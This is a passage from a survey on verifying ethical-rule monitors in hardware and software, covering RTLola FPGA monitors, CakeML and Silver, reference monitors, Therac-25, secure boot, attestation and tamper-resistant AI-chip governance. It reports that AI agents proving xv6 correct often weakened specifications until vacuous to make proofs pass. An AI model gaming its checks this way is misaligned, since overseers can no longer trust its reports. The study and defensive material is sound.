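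A temporal logic formula is either true or false, but an aircraft monitor also has to do arithmetic. RTLola is a language for this purpose, whose rules define streams of values computed from sensor readings and set the conditions that trigger an alarm. A stream can refer to its own previous value, which is enough to express R2's counter.

*FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compile RTLola into a circuit of fixed size. A rule may average a sensor's readings over several seconds with no limit on how many arrive, so the circuit may not have room for them all. It therefore divides the period into intervals and stores only a sum and a count for each. If readings of 10.0 and 10.1 arrive in one interval and 9.9 in another, it stores (20.1, 2) and (9.9, 1), then divides 30.0 by 3 to get an average of 10.0. The monitors in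 the paper's case studies used less than 2 watts.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, they compiled three sets of rules. One detects when the aircraft leaves its permitted area, one checks for implausible sensor readings, and one compares the GPS with the motion sensors.

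| Rules | Flip-flops (one stored bit each) | Look-up tables (used as logic) | Power when idle | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | 2,853 | 26,181 | 0.149 W | 1.871 W |
| Plausible readings | 4,792 | 34,630 | 0.156 W | 2.085 W |
| Comparison of sensors | 3,441 | 23,261 | 0.150 W | 1.911 W |

No monitor needs more than 600 bytes of memory. The logic is much larger than R2's because the circuit must calculate, for instance, whether the flight path crosses any of the 12 sides of the permitted area. The paper also gives the look-up tables as shares of the board (71%, 67% and 46%), but these do not match the counts. On either set of figures, the three monitors as compiled would not fit together on one board.

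Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying recorded flights at their original speed with the same control computer. It detected all 12 crossings of the boundary. When they replayed data from a GPS receiver in an enclosed yard, where walls reflect the signal, it reported 113 problems with the GPS alone and 36 disagreements between the GPS and the motion sensors. The monitor could not influence the aircraft in these tests, so the results are evidence of detection but not of enforcement. A real flight test was still to come.

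Changing a rule on an FPGA is slow because compiling a specification usually takes more than 30 minutes, according to Schwenger. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay with a fixed circuit that reads its rule as data. In simulation, a small version of the circuit loaded a new rule in 41 clock cycles. The circuit can sit on the same chip as the processor it monitors.

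Its main component is a queue with one cell for each recent time step, marked "true", "false" or "maybe". For R2, each second would add a "maybe" cell. A call would turn every "maybe" from the last 120 seconds into "true". A cell still marked "maybe" after 120 seconds would become "false", and if an alarm had sounded in the second that cell represents, the robot would have broken the rule. This takes 121 cells where a purpose-built circuit uses a seven-bit counter, but the same hardware can check any rule that fits.

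The largest version handles 16 input signals, 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps. It occupies 0.55 mm², just over 0.1% of a typical processor chip, and gives a verdict in every cycle at 1.25 GHz. At that speed, 256 steps last about 0.2 microseconds, which is useful for monitoring a processor's instructions but far too short for a care robot's rules. R2 would fit if the circuit received one step a second. The ten-minute limit in ALMI's meal reminder would take 600 one-second steps, so it would need longer steps to fit.

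These figures come from design software, and Hebballi and colleagues do not report manufacturing a chip. They proved on paper that their abstract design evaluates each operator correctly, but they checked the generated hardware code only by simulation. Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) noted in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* that existing compilers, including the one from RTLola to hardware, also did not prove the resulting monitor correct. Their own compiler produces monitors that another tool can prove correct, but those monitors are software. For a circuit as small as R2's, model checking and equivalence checking could provide the missing proof for the hardware.

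### Ethical rules in hardware

All these hardware monitors check for technical faults or breaches of safety rules, such as an aircraft leaving its permitted area. None checks compliance with a rule that its designers present as ethical.

The closest work on explicitly ethical rules enforces them in software. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that wraps around an autonomous machine. The system translates sensor data into the conditions used in SLEEC rules, runs a formal model of the rules to find out what they require, and sends the corresponding tasks to the machine. Calinescu and colleagues describe ALMI's guardrails but do not mention a circuit.

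Moving such rules into hardware would often take only a few gates. In an example from De Sanctis and colleagues, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby. If someone is nearby, the drone must go home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. With one wire for each condition, the alarm output is on when the camera starts and nobody is nearby.

As with the nursing-home curtain rule, the result depends on how the designer brackets the exceptions. The software nests them, so a drone that finds a fire with nobody around has to sound the alarm. If the last applicable exception took priority instead, the alarm output would also need the condition "and the temperature is not above 35°C", and the rule would no longer require an alarm at that fire. Equivalence checking would accept either circuit as long as the netlist matched the code.

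The inputs are the larger obstacle. R2 is among the easiest ethical rules to put into a circuit because a smoke detector already produces an electrical signal. A circuit could time R3's ban just as exactly, but the *humanAssents* signal would come from speech-recognition software, which no proof about the gates covers.

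## Proving correctness from program to processor

The circuit for R2 is small because R2 is a simple rule. A module that ranks a planner's proposals, or applies dozens of rules with nested exceptions, is easier to write and revise as a program than as a circuit. But a processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from the program, and a fault in either the compiler or the processor can make a robot fail to make a call that the program specifies. Several groups have therefore also proved compilers and processors correct, and combined the proofs into a single theorem about software and hardware.

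### Refinement

Each of these proofs compares two descriptions of one system. The detailed description refines the abstract one if every behaviour it allows is also a behaviour that the abstract one allows. R2, for instance, allows a robot to call at any moment in the two minutes after a smoke alarm. A program that always calls after five seconds refines the rule, and a program that sometimes calls after 130 seconds does not. With ⊆ for "is contained in", a chain of two refinements looks like this:

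behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the program ⊆ behaviours the rule allows

The machine code therefore satisfies the rule. Engineers can prove each link separately, and the intermediate descriptions do not appear in the final statement.

Some small processors cannot multiply. When a program reaches a multiply instruction, the processor jumps to a piece of software, the handler, which computes the product by repeated addition. In *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction*, Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala (2024) used the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove that a program runs on such a processor just as it would on one with built-in multiplication, as long as the program stays within its own memory. The handler combines handwritten machine instructions with code compiled from a C-like language, but the theorem refers only to the processor's instructions.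 An auditor does not have to study the C-like language or its compiler, because a mistake in either would have made the proof fail.

An earlier version of the handler had a fault that testers easily miss. After each multiplication, it restored the old value of the stack pointer register. This was wrong if the product was supposed to go into that register, though programs rarely put it there.

### From a word count to a circuit

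In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) built a chain of proofs from a specification down to a circuit. They used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and Silver, a simple 32-bit processor they designed for the purpose. One of their examples is a program that counts the words in a text.

| Description | In the example | Link to the description above it |
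|---|---|---|
| Specification | A mathematical definition of the number of words in a text | |
| Source program | CakeML code | A proof that the program finishes with the right output |
| Machine code | A list of bytes | A theorem about the compiler, which covers all programs |
| Instruction set | A definition of what each Silver instruction does | Proofs that the code for reading input and writing output works as the compiler assumes |
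| Circuit | Verilog code | A proof that the circuit carries out the instructions |

According to the compiler theorem, the machine code behaves like the source program, except that it may run out of memory and stop early. The researchers ran the compiler inside the theorem prover HOL, so they also proved that it produced this exact machine code.

The proof linking the instruction set to the circuit has to relate instructions to clock cycles. An instruction is one step in the definition of the instruction set, but it takes the circuit several cycles, and more if the memory is slow to respond. Lööw and colleagues proved that for any number *k* of instructions there is a number *m* of clock cycles after which the circuit's registers and memory hold what they should after *k* instructions. This result doesn't cover the cycles in between, so they also had to prove that nothing changes once the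 program has ended.

The final theorem has three main assumptions:

- The input is no longer than about 5 MB.
- At the start, the memory holds the program, the code for input and output, and the text, and the processor's registers have their starting values.
- The memory, the start-up signal and the unit that handles output requests behave as the model describes.

Under these assumptions, the program running on the circuit eventually stops for good. Its output by then is the beginning of the right answer, and if the program reports success, its output is the whole answer.

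Lööw and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the CakeML compiler itself and ran the compiler on Silver, implemented on an FPGA board. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours, compared with two to three seconds on a modern Intel processor. Silver finishes each instruction before starting the next, which keeps both the design and the proof simple.

The four-hour wait is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a result after *some* number of clock cycles. That is not enough for R2, since a robot that called four hours after the alarm could satisfy such a theorem. To prove a deadline, engineers would have to assume a longest response time for the memory and then derive a maximum number of cycles for the program. They would also have to remove the exception for running out of memory. A module that ran out after the alarm but before the call would have written nothing, and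 empty output counts as the beginning of the right output.

### Assumptions that no machine can meet

Before Silver, the theorem about the CakeML compiler assumed a suitable machine. To connect the compiler to Silver, Lööw and colleagues had to prove that Silver met each of the theorem's assumptions. They found that one assumption, about memory addresses lining up with word boundaries, was inconsistent, so no machine could meet it. No one had noticed the inconsistency in the compiler's top-level theorem.

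An impossible assumption makes a theorem vacuously true, as the impossible condition did in Singh's proof about lying. Suppose a theorem about a care robot assumes that the list of alarms starts at an address that is both a multiple of four and one more than a multiple of four, which is impossible. A proof assistant would accept a proof that every such robot calls in time, and also a proof that every such robot stays silent, because no such robot could exist.

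The CakeML mistake was easy to fix, which suggests that the compiler's proof had not relied on the contradiction. Still, the earlier theorem, as written, guaranteed nothing about any computer. The surest protection against contradictory assumptions is to show that something satisfies them, as the researchers eventually did with Silver.

Contradictory axioms do more damage, because every proof in a project can use them. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, imagine a programmer who means to declare a constant as a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom allows a proof of any statement. Their remedy is to prove first that some value fits the description, as 0 does for the intended axiom.

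A theorem can also fail to prove anything useful when its assumptions are possible. In 2026 two researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a theorem from this project that was supposed to show that files survive a power failure. It assumed that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. Such a computer could exist, but proving something about it doesn't show that files survive on an ordinary one. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. The final theorem does cover files that persist from one session to the next.

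### The light-bulb controller

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, argue that earlier projects of this kind made verification easier by restricting how programs interact with the world, inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. All three criticisms apply to Silver, which has its own instruction set and holds the whole input in memory before the program starts.

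"Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System" describes a controller that receives network packets and switches a light bulb on or off. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that chip manufacturers also use. The application, device drivers, compiler and processor are all defined in Coq, with a machine-checked proof that they work correctly together.

The theorem guarantees that any sequence of inputs and outputs between the processor and its devices is the beginning of one that the specification allows. A valid command must set the bulb accordingly, and a malformed packet must leave it unchanged. This form suits a decision module better than the word count does, because the controller reacts to events for as long as it runs. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the bulb ever responds, so it would need a time limit to express R2.

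In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, a talk on the project, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) explained that they replaced the hardware and the software separately with verified versions. The verified hardware worked with mainstream software, and the verified software worked with mainstream hardware. This suggests that the formal description of the instruction set was not badly wrong, since a processor built to match a badly wrong description would probably have failed to run ordinary software.

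Much of the effort in both projects went into the boundaries between components. Erbsen and colleagues name as a key challenge making the proof modular, so that engineers can change one component without redoing the proofs of the others. Lööw and colleagues found that setting up the code between CakeML programs and Silver took significantly more work than they expected. A later paper, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, extends the approach to a server built with several languages and techniques.

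### What remains trusted

In a complete chain, the trusted computing base consists of the two ends and the proof checker. At the upper end is the specification, which only people can compare with what they want. At the lower end, Silver still depends on several things that the proof takes for granted:

| Trusted part | Possible fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model of Verilog | The synthesis tool interprets the code differently | Use only simple features of the language, as Silver does |
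| Synthesis tool | The finished circuit does not match the Verilog code | Equivalence checking, or a verified synthesis tool |
| FPGA chip and memory | A defect changes a stored value | Testing and error detection |
| Linux computer that loads the program and displays output | It loads the wrong program or loses a message | Simpler loading and a display wired directly to the board |
| Code that connects the processor to the board | Requests reach the memory in the wrong form | A proof about this code as well |
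| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | A second, independent checker |

The Linux computer was a convenience for the laboratory, but if a care robot's emergency calls took the same route as Silver's text output, the verified module would depend on an unverified operating system to reach the telephone.

Even so, the list is much shorter than it was. Lööw and colleagues point out that users of verified CakeML programs previously had to trust a whole operating system, a formal model of a commercial processor and the processor itself. Lööw later shortened their list further by building Lutsig, a synthesis tool that carries proved properties from the Verilog code to the netlist.

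CompCert, a verified C compiler, depends on different tools. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, and unverified software translates that code into another language, OCaml, before it can run. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CompCert has had bugs, some of which could produce wrong machine code without warning. They also cite an estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year, though they think it highly unlikely that compiler developers would exploit one by accident.

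### The VIPER dispute

A dispute over how much of a processor's design had been proved correct once led to a lawsuit. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a 32-bit processor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. Its designers described it at several levels, from a specification through a block diagram to the gates. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, used HOL to prove that the first detailed design met the specification, and completed part of the proof for the block diagram. Nobody extended the formal proof to the gates, where the laboratory relied on systematic simulation. Promoters nevertheless advertised VIPER as having a proven design.

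Cohn objected to such claims in *The notion of proof in hardware verification* (1989). She argued that a proof can relate one description to another but cannot cover a physical chip or a designer's intentions, because neither is a mathematical object. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misled it. The ministry contested the case.

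The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reported on the dispute in *Nature* that year. Critics held that "proved" required an unbroken formal derivation down to the gates. Defenders replied that mathematicians seldom write such derivations, and that careful argument combined with systematic checks also counted as proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on the question.

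Lööw and colleagues cite the controversy as a reason to specify exactly what a proof covers and how far down it goes. Silver is verified down to its Verilog code.

### Newer compilers

Soteria, the system that checks the plans of language-model agents, relies on Dafny, which is both a program verifier and a programming language. Designers could therefore write a decision module in Dafny and prove it correct. But researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) built replacements that are proved correct for a part of the language that includes loops, arrays and methods that call each other. Their compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, and CakeML's compiler then produces machine code. They have compiled and run 18 examples this way. Dafny's existing front end, which is unverified,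 still reads the source file, so it stays in the trusted computing base.

Modules that calculate distances can also fail because computers round numbers. Suppose a robot must stop if a person is less than 0.5 metres away, and the true distance is just below that. If the computer rounds it to exactly 0.5, the robot keeps moving, even though every step of its program is correct for exact numbers. In *HELIX*, Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2025) started from a mathematical formula for a monitor that checks whether a moving robot is keeping a safe distance from obstacles. They translated it through a series of languages, proved each translation correct, and analysed the rounding errors separately. They stopped at LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use, and left the step to machine code to other projects.

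### Proofs written by AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich compiled xv6 with an ordinary compiler and proved their theorems about the resulting machine code, so they did not need a verified compiler. If the compiler had made a mistake that broke one of these theorems, the proof would have failed.

This approach used to be impractical because any change to the source code moves instructions around and breaks proofs throughout the project. AI agents made it feasible. The two researchers planned the work and designed the main abstractions, and agents running in Claude Code wrote the proofs.

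| Measure | xv6 project |
|---|---|
| Program verified | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code |
| Proof development | about 1.6 million lines, including 0.3 million that other tools generated |
| Time | 102 days |
| Human instructions to the agents | 6,058, half of them 13 words or shorter |
| Cost of AI subscriptions | less than $3,000, plus rented computers |
| Repairing the proofs after a change to xv6 | typically 35 minutes |

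The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of RISC-V. One theorem states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This again limits what may happen, and a system that printed nothing would comply, so the researchers also ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds.

The researchers proved their theorems about xv6 running on a model of a RISC-V computer and did not verify a processor. In 77 tests comparing the model with two physical or simulated processors and an emulator, 35 discrepancies appeared. For example, the model's disk always completed requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes did not. The researchers had to correct the model and then repair the proofs that depended on it.

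The agents also created some of the risks described earlier. When a specification and its proof were in the same file, agents would often change the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it was vacuous, so the researchers kept specifications in separate files. AI has made proofs far easier to write, and the researchers do not have to read them because Rocq checks them. But somebody still has to check that the theorem is the right one by reading the definitions that give it its meaning. For the "hello world" theorem, these definitions come to 4,627 lines, in addition to the model of the processor core.

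### What an ethical module would need

Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, provide a pattern that would suit a decision module. They write the software for a small device as one function:

step: State × Event → State × list of Effects

The function takes the current state and an event, and returns a new state and a list of effects. Separate code collects the events and carries out the effects, so engineers can reason about the function as ordinary mathematics. For R2 and R3, the events would be a smoke alarm, a refusal, a clock tick and a connected call. The state would record any waiting alarm and any ban in force, and the only effect would be "dial".

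Bergeron and Gorna also let the device's maker list theorems that every application must prove. For a device that approves payments, their example is that it never signs anything outside an approved state. A maker of care robots could require a proof that no application dials during a ban unless a smoke alarm is waiting. Reviewers would read the theorem, and Rocq would check the proof for each new version of the program.

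Their system fits in 50 KiB of working memory, and they have run a toy payment application on a commercial device. But the approach requires trusting more parts, because an unverified compiler and an unverified interpreter sit between the proved function and the processor. So far, no proof shows that the translated program behaves like the original.

A full chain for R2 would combine several of these achievements. Engineers would have to define the rule in terms of the signals entering and leaving the processor, prove that the function follows it, and carry that proof through a verified compiler to a verified circuit. They would also have to add the limits on time and memory that the CakeML theorem lacks, and model the telephone connection. The few dozen lines of C in Formal Raising would be a good first candidate for a module that ranks actions, because they are short and CompCert can compile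 C.

Most of these proofs also assume that the program has a processor to itself. In a robot, the decision module may share a processor with the planner, and a faulty planner must not be able to overwrite the module's memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no user program can corrupt the memory of the xv6 operating system's kernel. In *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, Vijayaraghavan (2025) outlined a similar guarantee for small devices, based on a verified processor and a verified operating system. The processor was still in development.

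None of these projects ran an ethical decision module, and nobody appears to have published a proof that covers one from its rules to a processor. Even Bremner and colleagues, who verified their robot's decision module through a Java model, left the Python interpreter, operating system and processor unverified.

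## Protecting the hardware check from bypass, tampering and faults

A proof that a decision module obeys its rules covers only the actions that pass through the module. Suppose engineers have verified a circuit that stops the care robot ALMI from phoning for help during a ban. If the robot can also send text messages over the home's wireless network, it can break the rule while the proof remains valid. The same is true if a technician leaves the robot in a maintenance mode that skips the circuit, or if somebody replaces the chip.

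### Checking every action

Security researchers studied this problem long before anyone built ethical modules. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that computers holding military secrets should have a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
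- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why existing computers were insecure. On the HIS 635, for example, hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data on other devices, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with that restriction switched off, so the hardware check did not cover every attempt to access data. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

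Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the second requirement "complete mediation" and extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also warn against reusing the result of an earlier check, as the care robot did when it stored only a person's first answer.

Another of their principles is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually causes a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly. Refusing by default suits prohibitions, but not duties such as calling for help in a fire.

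### Five places for the check

Take a care robot that must not lift people against their will or grip them too hard. Its designers could put the check in any of these places:

| Place | Information available | What the check can stop | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Conversations, plans, recorded consent | Actions that this application proposes | Run a different application |
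| Operating system | Requests from all applications | Any request to use a motor, file or network | Replace the operating system or exploit a flaw in it |
| Protected area of the processor | Data that other software supplies | Actions that need its approval | Find a route that needs no approval |
| Separate chip | Signals on the wires connected to it | Commands that pass through it | Rewire the robot |
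| Interlock at the motor | Force, speed, position, current | The movement itself | Open the robot and alter the motor circuit |

A protected area is a part of the processor whose contents the operating system cannot read or change. It would control the motors only if the motor controller rejected every command that lacked the protected area's digital signature.

Checks lower in the table are generally harder to bypass, because any program that moves the arm has to use the motor. They also receive less information. A motor interlock can detect a force of 200 newtons, but the force is the same whether or not the person agreed to be lifted. A check at the loudspeaker cannot distinguish a lie from a true statement, because both are ordinary electrical signals. Running a "consent" wire to the motor interlock would not solve this, because speech-recognition software would have to set the signal,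 as in a circuit for R3.

### Rules in the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that ethical rules in a robot's application software are too easy to remove. In one story, terrorists steal a military robot and delete its ethical controls. In another, a company adds an "empathy" module to its hospital robots. One robot cares for a dying man whose young daughter will be left with nothing. It finds a television drama about a teacher who makes illegal drugs to provide for his family, and decides to do the same for the daughter.

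One proposal would put an "ethical substrate" in every robot's operating system, separating all higher-level software from the sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve every action, and ideally every added, deleted or updated module as well.

To show why modules need checking together, they turned the hospital story into logic:

- The empathy module imposes a duty to take care of the patient's needs.
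- An information module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
- The robot's general knowledge implies that it must have money to give money, that without a legal source it would have to sell drugs, and that selling drugs is illegal.
- The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes when checked on its own because that check leaves out the designers' ban. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord combined all the statements, a theorem prover found the contradiction.

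This is a good argument for checking modules together, but an application could run the same proof. The case for using the operating system depends on modules being unable to avoid the check, which is harder to achieve than the example suggests. The check relies on a list of what each module treats as obligatory, optional or forbidden, and a list supplied with the module may be wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want the substrate to reason in a very expressive logic, which they admit would be difficult to verify, while Anderson's third requirement favours something much simpler.

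They had not built the substrate, because their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. The system they were developing reasoned about ethics only after classifying a situation as ethically charged, which they acknowledge falls short of their own requirement. They compare removable ethical controls to speed limiters in cars, which many owners can disable with instructions from the internet.

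### Physical limits

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no written specification of "harm" can be complete, a claim the next section examines. As a backstop, Young proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that do not depend on its software. The limits are modelled on a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, regardless of what the software is doing.

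Such limits would reduce the damage from errors that nobody foresaw. They would not have stopped the hospital robot from selling drugs, which requires little force or speed. They can also cause harm, since a robot too weak to injure someone may be too weak to pull them out of a fire. Young presents physical limits as a complement to rules in software. The proposal is still a concept, and one suggested step is to model the circuits of existing robots to find which safety limits depend only on hardware.

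### The Therac-25 accidents

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, replaced hardware interlocks with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The combination to avoid, a full-strength beam without the X-ray equipment in its path, was therefore easy to define in physical terms.

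An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not reproduce all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, including to check the turntable's position.

In Tyler, Texas, an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the program was still setting the magnets, so it moved the turntable for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. This error gave two patients fatal overdoses in 1986. The Therac-20 had the same bug. When new students used one at the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, but its protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody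 was hurt.

A different bug caused the 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was needed. While waiting for the set-up to finish, the program repeatedly added 1 to this number. One byte can only count to 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as the number returned to 0. The beam came on with the turntable set for a positioning light, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

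A model checker could have found this overflow if its model used one-byte numbers. But Leveson and Turner warn against relying on fixing individual bugs to make a system safe. After the second accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, redesigned that part and claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. In September 1985 a consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed.

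The machine's measurements were also misleading. In the first Tyler accident, the radiation overwhelmed the dose detectors, and the screen showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second dose. An interlock that relied on the displayed dose would also have allowed the second dose.

AECL eventually added the independent sensor, a hardware interlock for the turntable, and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner conclude that software should never have sole responsibility for safety. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. One error may then disable both the main system and its backup.

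These interlocks work because sensors can detect the dangerous combination, but no sensor on the turntable could establish whether a patient had agreed to the treatment. Someone must also have identified the danger before an interlock can guard against it, and Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from faulty or missing requirements, not from coding errors.

### Secure boot and remote attestation

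A check that depends on consent or on the content of a conversation has to stay in software, where somebody could replace it. Secure boot is meant to prevent this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip.
2. This program checks the digital signature on the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. If anyone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the start-up stops.
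3. The firmware checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the decision module.

Many devices also store a minimum version number in secure memory and refuse older software, so an attacker cannot reinstall an approved version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that secure boot is still vulnerable to physical attack. A well-timed disturbance in the power supply can make the signature check pass when it should fail. A common defence is to repeat the check and compare the results.

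Remote attestation gives evidence of a machine's software to someone elsewhere, such as a health inspector:

1. During start-up, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of each program and stores it in protected memory.
2. The inspector sends the robot a random number.
3. The robot's chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved programs. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.

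A formal proof can show that a program with a certain fingerprint follows its specification, and attestation can show that a particular robot started with that program. Neither shows that the specification is right. If the hospital's mistranslated rule about sharing records were in the approved version, every robot would pass attestation and still share the records of patients who had objected.

The fingerprints describe the software the robot loaded, so they do not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to alter the running program. Attestation also does not stop an owner from running other software, so the inspector has to act on a failed check, for example by cutting off the robot's access to patient records.

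### Detecting tampering

Attestation is worthless if somebody extracts the secret key, because they can then sign any fingerprint they like. Engineers protect the key with one of several kinds of enclosure:

- A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, much like a seal on a medicine bottle.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires. If an attacker cuts the mesh, a circuit erases the key or permanently disables the chip.
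- Some designs calculate the key from the electrical properties of the mesh itself. Damage to the mesh changes those properties, so the key is lost. This needs no battery, but calculating the key may take seconds, and some attacks call for a response within milliseconds.

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. It is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a government.

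False tamper alarms matter more in a care robot than in a bank's computer. If the robot falls down the stairs and cracks its enclosure, the tamper response could erase the key it needs to place an emergency call. Designers could keep a simple siren separate from the part that shuts down, so the robot can still call for help.

### Random faults and altered chips

Hardware can also fail without an attacker, for example when a stray particle changes a stored bit. In the smoke alarm circuit described earlier, such a change could clear the flag that records a waiting alarm, and the circuit would never report the missed call. If the particle instead changed the top bit of the counter at second 30, the count would jump to 94 and the circuit would report a violation 64 seconds early. The correctness proof covers neither case, because it assumes that bits change only as the design specifies.

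A common protection against faults is to run three copies of the check and accept the majority result. If each copy fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least two fail with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 1/1,000, that is about 3 in a million. The calculation does not apply to design errors, because all three copies share them. Three copies of the Therac-25 program running in step would all have skipped the turntable check on the same pass.

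Someone could also alter a chip during design or manufacture so that it misbehaves only in rare conditions. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying checking processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs. A single altered chip could not then approve a forbidden action, though they warn that one compromised processor might still sabotage the machine's normal use.

They also suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors scan 100, they have about a 37% chance of missing them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). If an attacker alters only one robot's chip, random scans will almost certainly miss it. Thorough inspection may also destroy the chip, which would rule out inspecting every chip before use.

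### Hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips

Proposals for governing advanced AI combine many of these protections. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, called for a processor on each AI chip that checks whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules, with no technically feasible way to bypass the check. According to the memo, a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

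*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design in more detail. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. It could also block work that breaks a rule, such as a very large training run without a required licence.

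Most of this existed only on paper in April 2025:

| Component | State in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attestation for AI chips | Early release from Nvidia for single servers, with no claim to resist sophisticated physical attack |
| Processor that measures an AI chip's power use | One prototype |
| Processor that all the chip's data must pass through | Design |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure for AI chips | Design, though smaller cryptographic devices have such enclosures |
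| Rules that several governments must approve | Proposal |

The power-measuring prototype takes its readings from outside the chip. Only the design that routes all data through the guarantee processor would provide complete mediation.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimate that new chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips from frontier AI development. Even if work began in April 2025, this would not happen before about the end of 2028. Adding parts such as a replacement network card to existing machines would be faster but easier to undo.

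*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes these devices as conceptual and recommends working on simpler measures at the same time, such as chips that need a valid licence to run. Evidence of progress in 2026 is scarce, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete device.

Even a finished device could enforce only rules about computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user who searches a computer system for security flaws. The chip cannot determine whether the user intends to fix or exploit them.

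### Fixed and updatable rules

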